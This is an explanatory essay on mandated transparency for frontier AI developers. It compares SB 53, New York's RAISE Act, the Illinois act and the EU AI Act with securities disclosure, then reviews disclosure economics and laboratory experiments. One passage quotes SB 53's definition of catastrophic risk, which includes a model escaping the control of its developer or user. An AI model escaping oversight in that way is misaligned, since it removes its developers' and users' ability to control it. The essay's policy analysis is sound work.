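# What Securities Disclosure Research Suggests About Mandated Transparency for AI Developers

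## What financial and AI disclosure laws require

Mandatory disclosure is information that the law requires a company to publish or file. The best-known disclosure rules in the United States are about ninety years old and cover companies that sell shares or bonds to the public. Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have put comparable duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. These developers must now, or will soon have to, explain how they test for severe risks, report on each new model, and give some of what they learn to a government office.

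AI disclosure rules are too new for anyone to know much about their effects, but economists have spent decades measuring what companies put in their financial reports and what happens when the rules change. How much of that research applies to AI depends partly on what each law requires and who can act on the information disclosed.

### US securities law

Congress passed the two founding statutes of federal securities law after the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company selling securities to the public to file a registration statement describing its business, finances and managers, and to give buyers the main part of it as a prospectus. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers later trading. It created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and requires public companies to keep reporting year after year. Neither Act lets the SEC stop an offering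 merely because the investment is a poor one. Some states had laws that allowed this, but Congress chose to let companies sell bad securities as long as they described them truthfully.

Companies do most of their continuing reporting on three forms. The annual Form 10-K covers, in a fixed order, the business, its "risk factors", pending lawsuits, management's discussion of the results, and financial statements that an outside auditor has checked against common accounting rules. Form 10-Q is a shorter quarterly report, with financial statements that the auditor has reviewed but not audited. Companies must file Form 8-K, usually within four business days, after certain events listed in SEC rules, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor, a director's departure, or a serious cyberattack. All three forms go into EDGAR, the SEC's free public database, which made much of the research on disclosure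 possible by letting anyone compare a company's filing with a competitor's or with its own from the year before.

Companies can leave much of what they know off these forms. Whether they must disclose a fact often depends on whether it is material, and the standard definition comes from a 1976 Supreme Court case, *TSC Industries v. Northway*. National Industries had bought about a third of TSC's voting shares and then proposed to buy all of TSC's assets. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the proxy statement, the document asking shareholders for their votes, left out facts about how much control National already had. The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this too loose and warned that managers afraid of liability would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It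 held instead that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, disclosing the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court extended the test to investors who buy and sell shares, and addressed how it applies to events that may never happen. Basic had publicly denied being in merger talks when it was in them. The Court held that whether such talks are material depends on both the probability of the event and its magnitude. Suppose a merger has a one-in-ten chance of going through and would raise the share price by half. The prospect is then worth about 5 percent of today's price, and a reasonable investor would probably want to know about it. By the same arithmetic, an unlikely event can be material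 if the loss would be large enough, and the AI laws are mostly about events of this kind.

In theory, investors can act on what they learn in two ways, the first of which is to trade. Those who discover that a company is in worse shape than they believed will sell, or refuse to pay the old price. The share price then falls, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise new money and reduces the wealth of managers who own shares. Only a few people need to read the filings for this to work, because professional traders who read a 10-K closely can move the price, and buyers who have never opened one then pay a price that reflects its contents.

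Investors who overpaid for shares because a company misled the market can also sue to recover their loss if the price drops when the truth comes out. *Basic* made this easier by letting courts presume that investors relied on the market price, and so on any false statement that had distorted it, even if they never read the statement. Both remedies therefore depend on the share price.

### California's SB 53

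California enacted its disclosure law, SB 53, after a stronger bill failed. The earlier bill, SB 1047, would have set up a regulatory framework in 2024 to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened experts in the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The California State Assembly committee that analysed SB 53 recounts this history and describes the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

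The working group's report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, described its approach as "trust, but verify". Developers know far more about their own models than any official does, so government must rely on them for much of its information. The report's historical cases, including tobacco and fossil fuels, involved industries whose own researchers understood a danger long before the public did. It proposed that outsiders be able to check what companies say, through published information, third-party evaluation and whistleblower protections. Senator Wiener, the sponsor of SB 53, cited the phrase in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* when he expanded the bill in July 2025.

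Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The EU's computing threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

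The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. According to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a public database of AI laws, this is the risk that a frontier model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes bias, fraud by human users and the slow loss of jobs.

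SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and risks from models it uses internally. The developer decides what to say on each topic. No provision sets the threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, whereas a 10-K filer must compute its profit by accounting rules that someone else wrote. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of a material modification, publish the new version with a justification.

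A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. The report can be part of the system card that most developers already issue. Smaller frontier developers need to provide only a website, a way to contact them, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of any outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under the framework. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that it used none.

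SB 53 does not require a developer to publish a transparency report on a model it keeps for its own staff, because the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Large developers must instead send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. The office also receives confidential reports of critical safety incidents. From 2027, it must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about those incidents, but it does not have to produce one about the internal-use summaries.

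SB 53 also lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### New York and Illinois

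New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started as a different kind of bill but ended up similar to California's SB 53. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Whole paragraphs of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match SB 53 almost word for word, including those on the two coverage thresholds, the ten topics, the transparency report and the 30-day rule.

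New York's law is closer to the securities model than California's. It requires a large frontier developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics, while California's requires a description of how it "approaches" them. The regulator is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, and this office must agree to the developer's schedule for internal-use summaries. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file and renew it every two years or when the facts change. If the developer is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. Federal securities law uses the same threshold to require investors in public companies to disclose their stakes. The New York office can also write rules and may consider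 further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power to add to the contents of a framework or transparency report.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. It too follows California's text closely, but it adds two requirements. Large developers must provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, and an independent third party must audit compliance every year. No other state had required such an audit, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary. California's SB 53 originally contained no audit duty, but the state has since adopted standards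 for third-party AI audits, which the governor's office calls the first in the nation, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

In Illinois, the disclosure statement requirement and whistleblower protections start on January 1, 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements start a year later. The Act sets no separate start date for transparency reports, so that duty appears to begin when the Act takes effect in 2027.

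Lawyers disagree on whether these state laws amount to one regime or several. Levi and colleagues at Skadden see an emerging "patchwork." Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three statutes substantially harmonized and treats them as a de facto national standard, reasoning that a frontier model will operate in all three states anyway. On disclosure, the statutory texts support the second reading. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, likewise finds that the three laws are all organized around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

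All three states' laws use the word "material" without defining it. A developer must justify a "material modification" and may not make a "materially false or misleading statement", and a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk". The test in *TSC* was based on a shareholder deciding how to vote. SB 53's opening findings refer to informing "the government and the public", which identifies an audience but not a decision it has to make. A judge could borrow the securities test and replace the shareholder with a reasonable member of the public, but it is hard to see what decision that person would be making.

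### The European Union and training data

The EU's 2024 AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* (2026) lists the main duties, which are in Articles 53 to 55. Every provider must keep technical documentation of the model, give usable documentation to companies that build the model into their own products, respect EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models that count as posing "systemic risk" must also test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, secure the models, and report serious incidents. A model falls into this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations or if the European Commission's AI Office designated it.

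A Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance another way. Most of the large American developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires a safety framework, much like the one California requires, and a "Model Report" with the risk assessment for each model. Developers must send the AI Office the framework within five business days of confirming it, and the Model Report normally by the time the model reaches the market. They must publish summarized versions of these documents only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

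Most of the disclosure California requires thus goes to the public, while most of what Europe requires goes to a regulator. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, draws this contrast. A regulator can ask for more than a company would post on a website, but journalists, academics and rival developers cannot check information that only the regulator sees.

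California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems released since January 1, 2022. It covers far more companies than SB 53 because it has no computing or revenue threshold. According to the summary of existing law in SB 53's digest, reproduced by CalMatters, developers had to post this documentation by January 1, 2026, and must do so again before making each new system or substantial modification available to Californians. The documentation is a high-level summary that covers matters such as the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law has narrow exemptions for some security, aviation and defense systems.

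| Law | What the company discloses | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act, Form 10-K | Business, risks, management's discussion, audited accounts | SEC and public | Every year |
| Exchange Act, Form 10-Q | Unaudited accounts and updates | SEC and public | After each of the first three quarters |
| Exchange Act, Form 8-K | Listed events | SEC and public | Usually within four business days |
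| SB 53 | Safety framework | Public | Since January 2026; material changes within 30 days |
| SB 53 | Transparency report | Public | By release of a new or substantially modified model |
| SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule |
| RAISE Act | Framework and transparency report, as in SB 53 | Public | From January 2027, with SB 53's timing |
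| RAISE Act | Internal-use summaries | Department of Financial Services, in confidence | From January 2027; every three months or on an agreed schedule |
| RAISE Act | Ownership and contact statement | Department of Financial Services | From January 2027; every two years or on a material change |
| Illinois Act | Transparency report, with machine-readable risk summaries from large developers | Public | By release of the model |
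| Illinois Act | Internal-use summaries | State emergency management agency, in confidence | Every three months or on an agreed schedule |
| Illinois Act | Framework; redacted audit report | Public; the audit report also to the agency and Attorney General | From January 2028; audit every year |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation | AI Office | On request |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Public | By the time the model reaches the market |
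| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework and Model Report | AI Office; summaries to the public where necessary | Framework within five business days; report normally by market release |
| AB 2013 | Summary of training data | Public | Before each release or substantial modification |

### Federal law

Congress could replace the state rules, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. As of early December 2026, no federal statute had done so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June House draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have suspended state AI laws, including AB 2013, for three years. The two sponsors revised it over seven weeks and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. The act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo third-party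 audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, according to the announcement carried by Capitol Releases. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would go well beyond disclosure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the federal government to stop a release, and override state AI laws. President Trump's December 2025 executive order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but it cannot repeal them.

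### What the evidence has to answer

The securities disclosure system depends on the share price. Investors can profit from reading filings carefully, and a company loses money when investors find out what it hid. A safety framework has no market price, so the argument for AI disclosure needs evidence for steps that securities lawyers can more or less assume.

A frontier developer writes its own summaries, chooses its own redactions, and sets out in its framework how it decides when a changed model needs a new report. Public companies have less discretion over what they disclose, but researchers have still been able to measure how they use it.

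Under the state laws, companies will publish long documents on their websites and submit short confidential ones to government offices. In financial markets, a few expert traders who read disclosures can correct a share price for everyone else. It is much less clear which experts would read a system card on the public's behalf, or whether they would see a missing test result as a warning.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, but the developer writes that framework and can change it, as long as it posts a justification within 30 days. This might lead a developer to test its models more carefully or to promise less in its framework.

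## What theory says about when companies stay silent

A company with good news has good reason to publish it, so readers can reasonably suspect that a silent company has something worse to report. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, this suspicion leads every company but the very worst to disclose voluntarily, so a law requiring disclosure adds nothing. Economists call this result unraveling. The conditions are demanding, and later theorists have worked out how many companies stay silent when each one fails.

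### Why silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he writes "at least six apples", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because with seven he would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty.

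The same thing happens step by step in a market. Suppose that companies are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no company disclosed, buyers would pay the average, 50, and every company above 50 would gain by disclosing. The remaining silent companies would average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would disclose as well. The average among silent companies would then drop to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on, until the only companies still silent were those at 0, which have nothing to gain by disclosing.

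The argument does not depend on values being evenly spread. If buyers pay a price P for a silent company, any company worth more than P will disclose. The silent ones are then all worth P or less, and their average value is below P. Buyers would be overpaying, so they would keep cutting the price until it reached the lowest possible value.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot falsify them. To prove it, he had to assume that the buyer responds sensibly to any report, including an unexpected one. This rules out an outcome in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore never makes a useful one.

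Unraveling rests on four main assumptions:

1. Disclosure costs the company nothing.
2. Readers can verify what the company discloses.
3. Readers know that the company has the information.
4. Readers notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it.

The company must also know which results its readers will like. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes research suggesting that companies unsure of this may find it safer to say nothing. AI developers can face the same difficulty, since a test showing that a model is very good at finding software vulnerabilities may attract some customers but alarm a regulator.

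### When disclosure is costly

Robert Verrecchia published the standard model of costly disclosure in 1983, and Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derives it for students at Stanford. Suppose that disclosing costs every company the same amount, c. Let T be the quality of a company that does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. If it discloses, it receives T and keeps T − c. If it stays silent, it receives the average quality of the silent companies, which range from 0 to T and so average T/2. Therefore:

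T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

If disclosure costs 10, companies worth less than 20 stay silent, and buyers pay 10 for each of them. A company worth 19 is underpriced at 10, but it would net only 9 after paying to prove its value. Once the cost reaches 50, no company gains by disclosing.

Buyers in this model estimate the quality of silent companies correctly on average, because they know it lies between 0 and 20. But they cannot tell a company at 2 from one at 18. If quality means the safety of an AI model, differences matter most in this part of the range.

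Posting a document online costs almost nothing, so theorists usually focus on the proprietary cost, which is the harm a company suffers when competitors or others use what it discloses. Some good news doesn't have this cost. Smith distinguishes news about a company's own strengths, such as progress on its technology, from news about the whole market, such as strong demand. News about a company's strengths may discourage competitors, which gives the company another reason to publish it, while good news about the market attracts them. For an AI developer, a detailed account of a safeguard could help competitors copy it or attackers get around it, even if the safeguard works well.

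A disclosure cost does not always produce silence. It does in the example because the gap between the company at the cut-off and the average silent company narrows as the cut-off falls, until closing it is no longer worth 10. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure can survive when extremely bad outcomes are common enough, because the average value of silent companies then stays so low that even a poor company will pay to separate itself from them. This applies to catastrophic AI risks only if the people paying the company mark it down by the full size of the possible disaster. Its investors have little reason to do that, since a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

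Bertomeu and colleagues also let the disclosure cost vary between companies in ways outsiders cannot see. They fitted this version to managers' earnings forecasts, many of which contained bad news. A single fixed cost cannot explain the bad-news forecasts, because only companies with good enough news would pay it. Old information, like a high cost, can also lead to silence. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) presents a model in which those with recent observations pay to certify them and those with stale ones keep quiet. An AI developer that has modified its model since its last tests might also keep quiet.

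### When there may be nothing to disclose

In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom suggested relaxing this assumption but left the work to others. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would be of no use to a competitor. In his explanation, some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one of them. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended Dye's model.

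Suppose that a company has test results with probability p and that disclosing them is free. There are now two kinds of silent company. A share 1 − p of all companies have no results, and their average quality is 50. A share p × T/100 have results below the cut-off T, and their average is T/2. The company at the cut-off must do equally well either way, so T has to equal the average quality of everyone who is silent:

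T = [50(1 − p) + p(T/100)(T/2)] / [(1 − p) + p(T/100)]

With t = T/100, multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. The positive solution is t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p))/p, and the cut-off T is 100t.

| Chance that a company has results | Cut-off, and price of a silent company | Share of all companies hiding results | Share of all companies that are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 21% | 71% |
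| 75% | 33 | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 22% | 32% |
| 99% | 9 | 9% | 10% |

As more companies test, a silent company is more likely to be hiding a bad result. When half of companies have results, about three in ten of the silent ones are hiding them, and when nine-tenths have results, about seven in ten are. However, the share of all companies that hide results is about the same in both cases, because when more companies test, more have a bad result to hide. That share falls substantially only when nearly all companies test.

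The two obstacles also reinforce each other. Under an equation from Bertomeu and colleagues that combines them, if disclosure costs 10 and one company in ten has no results, the cut-off is about 35, compared with 20 for the cost alone and 24 for the uncertainty alone. Uncertainty can also cause silence where a cost alone would not. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that an equilibrium with some silence exists at every level of cost, as long as there is any chance that the company has nothing to disclose.

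### When readers miss the silence

Some readers do not realise that anything is missing. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, modelled a monopolist selling to a mix of consumers who know that a product may have harmful effects and consumers who have never thought about it. The company is less likely to disclose when more of its consumers are of the second kind.

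As a rough illustration, suppose that in the running example disclosure is free and every company has results, but one reader in five takes silence to mean average quality. If companies care about their average reputation among all readers, the cut-off for disclosing rises from 0 to about 17. Nothing corrects the public's opinion of an AI developer the way professional traders correct a share price.

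Readers may also be unable to absorb everything. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N results, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k best. The buyer understands this and assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported, but never learns how much worse they are. The assumption about readers is also the easiest to test in a laboratory, and experimenters have found that people are often not suspicious enough.

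### Requiring a test without requiring its result

The uncertain-information model suggests a fairly modest rule for AI developers, in which the law requires every developer to run a given test but leaves publishing the result optional. In a survey of earlier models, *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unraveling fails when a company cannot prove that it lacks evidence. Under a testing requirement, no developer could claim to have no result. In the example with both obstacles, the cut-off would drop from 35 to 20, and only the companies deterred by the cost would still be silent.

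A law could instead require developers to say whether they ran the test. Readers could then judge those that had run it as if testing were compulsory. SB 53's rule on outside evaluators already includes a limited duty of this kind.

This second rule has a drawback, because companies have more reason to test when they can hide bad results. When half of companies have results and all may stay silent, a company that tests can expect about 59 on average, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. A company that does not test gets 41. If every company must say whether it tested, both can expect 50, so the reward for testing disappears. Developers have other reasons to test, such as finding faults they can fix, but a regulator that doubts those are enough would do better to require testing.

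Even then, a developer might comply by choosing a weak test. Suppose readers' average estimate of the model is 50, the best possible result raises it only to 60, the worst lowers it only to 40, and every result in between is equally likely. If disclosure costs 10, no developer would publish, because even the best result would raise the estimate by no more than the cost. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarizes the general finding, published by Verrecchia in 1990, that the less precise the information, the higher the cut-off for disclosing it.

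Requiring publication as well does not solve this. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report whatever the investigation finds. The judge initially believes there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty, and will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a flawed investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones. Half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, which just meets the judge's threshold, so the judge convicts all of them despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. The conviction rate doubles to 60 percent.

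A developer could design a safety test in the same way. Suppose 30 percent of models are safe and customers accept any model with at least a 50 percent chance of being safe. The test that gets the most models accepted passes all the safe models and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones. Half of the models that pass are then unsafe, even though the developer publishes every result truthfully.

Competition between developers might limit this. A developer that knew its model was safe would want a harder test to prove it, and readers could treat an easy test much as they would treat silence. But readers would have to know what a harder test looks like, and few people outside the industry do. Having someone other than the developer choose the test is more dependable, so a duty to test is useful mainly when the law, or an outsider appointed under it, also defines what counts as a test.

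### How a partial mandate changes voluntary disclosure

Laws rarely require companies to disclose everything, and what they do require affects what a company's silence about the rest implies. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory of how new reporting requirements change what companies disclose voluntarily. Voluntary disclosure can increase or decrease, as the example with a cost of 10 shows.

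Suppose a law makes every company publish a grade, at no cost, showing whether it is in the top or bottom half. Companies between 0 and 20 stay silent about the details, as before. But companies between 50 and 70, which used to disclose, now stay silent too, because their grade already separates them from the worst companies and proving their exact quality is no longer worth the cost of 10. Readers learn nothing new about the worst companies and lose details about those between 50 and 70. An AI audit that produced only a public verdict of "compliant" could have this effect.

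If the law instead requires full disclosure from any company below 20, silence shows that a company is above 20. That is a good enough signal for companies between 20 and 40 to stop disclosing. A fifth of companies are still silent, but they are now mediocre instead of the worst. Smith cites a 2021 model by Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue in which the mandate that minimizes disclosure costs is similarly "conservative", an accounting term for rules that favor reporting bad news. Duties to report safety incidents also target bad news, although under SB 53 the public will see only anonymized totals.

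Companies can also adapt how they comply. Dye (1985), in *Strategic Accounting Choice and the Effects of Alternative Financial Reporting*, assumed that a company chooses among the permitted accounting methods partly by how well each one protects its proprietary information. An AI developer writing a safety framework has more freedom to choose an approach that protects such information than a company filing a 10-K.

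### When the harm falls on others

Grossman concluded that if disclosure were free, the law would need to forbid lying but not require disclosure. He also thought broad disclosure duties could backfire because sellers afraid of being sued would swamp buyers with irrelevant facts, much the same concern the Supreme Court raised in *TSC*. But he thought broad duties could help when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects in a house. Most readers of a system card are in that position. Grossman warned readers to treat his policy conclusion "with extreme caution" where disclosure is costly, partly because of externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside the transaction.

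The proprietary cost itself creates one externality. If a competitor copies a safety method that a developer has described, the developer counts this as a loss, but the competitor's users may be safer. The developer will therefore disclose less than would be best for everyone. But forcing it to publish everything could weaken its incentive to invent such methods. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise in which commercially sensitive details about development would go only to government, while information on risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own. The paper acknowledges that the two categories overlap, since a new alignment technique can be both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

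The other externality is the harm that an unsafe model does to people who neither buy from the developer nor invest in it. Unraveling works because the people who punish silence are also the ones who pay the company. Suppose that customers and investors care about only a share s of any difference in safety, because the rest of the harm would fall on strangers. The company at the cut-off now compares sT − c with sT/2, so the cut-off becomes 2c/s. With a cost of 10, the cut-off is 20 if they care about all of the difference and 40 if they care about half, and no developer discloses if they care about a fifth or less.

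SB 53 addresses risks of this kind. Most victims of a catastrophe would probably have no dealings with the company whose model contributed to it. Investors have some reason to worry about lawsuits, new regulation and a damaged reputation, so s is above zero. No one has measured it, but it would have to be close to one for investor pressure to replace a disclosure law. If so much of the harm falls on outsiders, the argument for a mandate is stronger than the usual one in securities law, where most of the people a company misleads are its own investors.

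The argument shows that voluntary disclosure will probably fall short, but it does not show that a mandate is worth its cost. In their review of research on financial disclosure rules, *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, Leuz and Wysocki (2015) described evidence on externalities as central to the economic case for regulation. They found very little such evidence because most studies had measured effects on individual companies.

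Mandated disclosures must also reach someone who can act on them. Bystanders cannot respond by paying less for the product, because they never bought it. Kolt and colleagues propose sending safety information to government bodies with the technical skill to understand it and the legal authority to respond. Publication alone will protect bystanders less, unless customers, journalists or voters press the developer on their behalf.

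## What laboratory experiments show about missing and complicated information

Investors rarely learn what a company left out of its report, so researchers can't easily tell whether investors judged the omission correctly. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what each "company" knows, forbids lying, makes disclosure free and tells everyone what each side stands to gain. If people can still profit from hiding information under those conditions, the most likely explanation is that readers make mistakes, since there are no disclosure costs or lawsuits to fear.

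### Silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unraveling with a two-person game. The sender learns a secret number and can reveal it or say nothing, but can't misreport it. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is to the number, and the sender earns more the higher the guess is.

In practice, senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, so senders could benefit from withholding a bad number.

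Feedback made a large difference. When receivers learned the true number immediately after every round, play moved towards the full disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom predicted. Without that feedback, many receivers stayed too trusting. Readers of a system card mostly lack such feedback. A developer that leaves out a test result will rarely publish it later, and severe accidents are hopefully too rare for readers to learn much from them about what an omission means.

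### Complicated reports

A law can require a company to disclose information and still let it decide how hard its report is to read. In a companion experiment, reported in *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) required senders to disclose and let them choose how difficult to make their reports. They recruited 294 people, aged 25 or younger, to a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each played 30 rounds, switching at random between sender and receiver, and learned the true number after each round.

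The sender had to disclose a whole number between 1 and 10. The sender could show it as a single figure or as a computer-generated list of up to 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. The receiver had 60 seconds to work out the total and guess. The logic of unraveling applies here too. A sender with a good number should state it plainly, so the receiver should take a long list as a sign of a bad one.

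Senders used long lists far more than that, and reports averaged almost ten numbers. Senders with a 1 or 2 chose lists of at least 15 numbers more than 72 percent of the time, and senders with a 9 or 10 chose lists of five or fewer about as often. Senders with middling numbers used the long lists about a third of the time, even in the second half of the session.

This worked because receivers guessed too high. When a list had 16 to 20 numbers, the true total averaged 3.6 and the guesses averaged 4.2. Part of the gap arose because nobody could guess below 1, so a mistake in adding a list that totaled 1 could only raise the guess. But receivers also overestimated totals in the middle of the range when lists were long, even though mistakes there could go either way. By the experimenters' measure, a sender whose total was 2 earned 71 percent more than if every receiver had drawn the right conclusion.

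Most receivers knew that a long list was a bad sign. Asked afterwards to estimate the average number behind the longest lists, they said 2.5, which was lower than the true average. Only about one in eight guessed too high. But receivers seem to have forgotten this suspicion when they had a total in front of them. A receiver who quickly adds a long list and gets 7 should doubt the arithmetic, because a sender with a 7 would probably have said so plainly, but a receiver who trusts the arithmetic will guess 7. About a third of participants thought they had done better on an addition test than they had, and they overestimated the numbers behind long lists by more than the others did.

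Jin and colleagues modeled the guesses statistically to see which mistakes could explain them. Arithmetic errors did not reproduce the overrating of middling numbers, even when combined with the one receiver in eight who was naive about senders' motives. The model reproduced it only after they added overconfidence. The shares are approximate because they asked about beliefs at the end and did not pay for accurate answers.

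Feedback had largely solved the problem of silence, but it helped much less with long lists. Receivers lost less money as the session went on, but in the last ten rounds they were still overrating long lists at a similar rate. Senders with a 10 cut their average list from 5.8 numbers in the first ten rounds to 2.5 in the last ten, while those with low numbers made theirs longer. A long list therefore became stronger evidence of a low number, but receivers still didn't make full use of it.

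Companies can also comply with a disclosure duty by making vague statements that tell readers little. In an experiment by Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, senders had to tell the truth but could name a set of possible values that included the true one. When the rules forced senders to be precise, they conveyed more information and naive receivers were better off. SB 53 has few rules requiring precision in safety frameworks.

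In three large experiments by de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues, on tasks such as visual perception and gambles with several stages, most people undervalued the options that seemed complex to them, so people don't always overrate what they find complicated. Complexity might therefore hurt a developer whose safeguard is hard to explain, and help one that is hiding a weak result among technical details. A regulator that wanted shorter reports would have to work out which kind of developer it was dealing with.

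### Disclosed conflicts of interest

A developer that assesses its own model has a financial interest in the result. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people discount advice when they know the adviser has such an interest. Advisers looked closely at jars of coins and recommended a value to estimators, who had seen the jars only briefly and from a distance. The estimators earned money for accuracy, but some of the advisers earned more when the estimate was high.

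When those advisers had to disclose how they were paid, they exaggerated more. Cain and colleagues suggest they did so because they expected estimators to discount their advice and because they felt that having warned estimators made it morally acceptable to exaggerate. Estimators did not discount the advice enough to offset the added exaggeration.

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, got the same result with a different task. Each of 97 advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that 409 were filled in. An advisee who could see only nine dots had to estimate how many were filled in, and won $5 for coming within ten. The adviser won $5 if the estimate was too high, or $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

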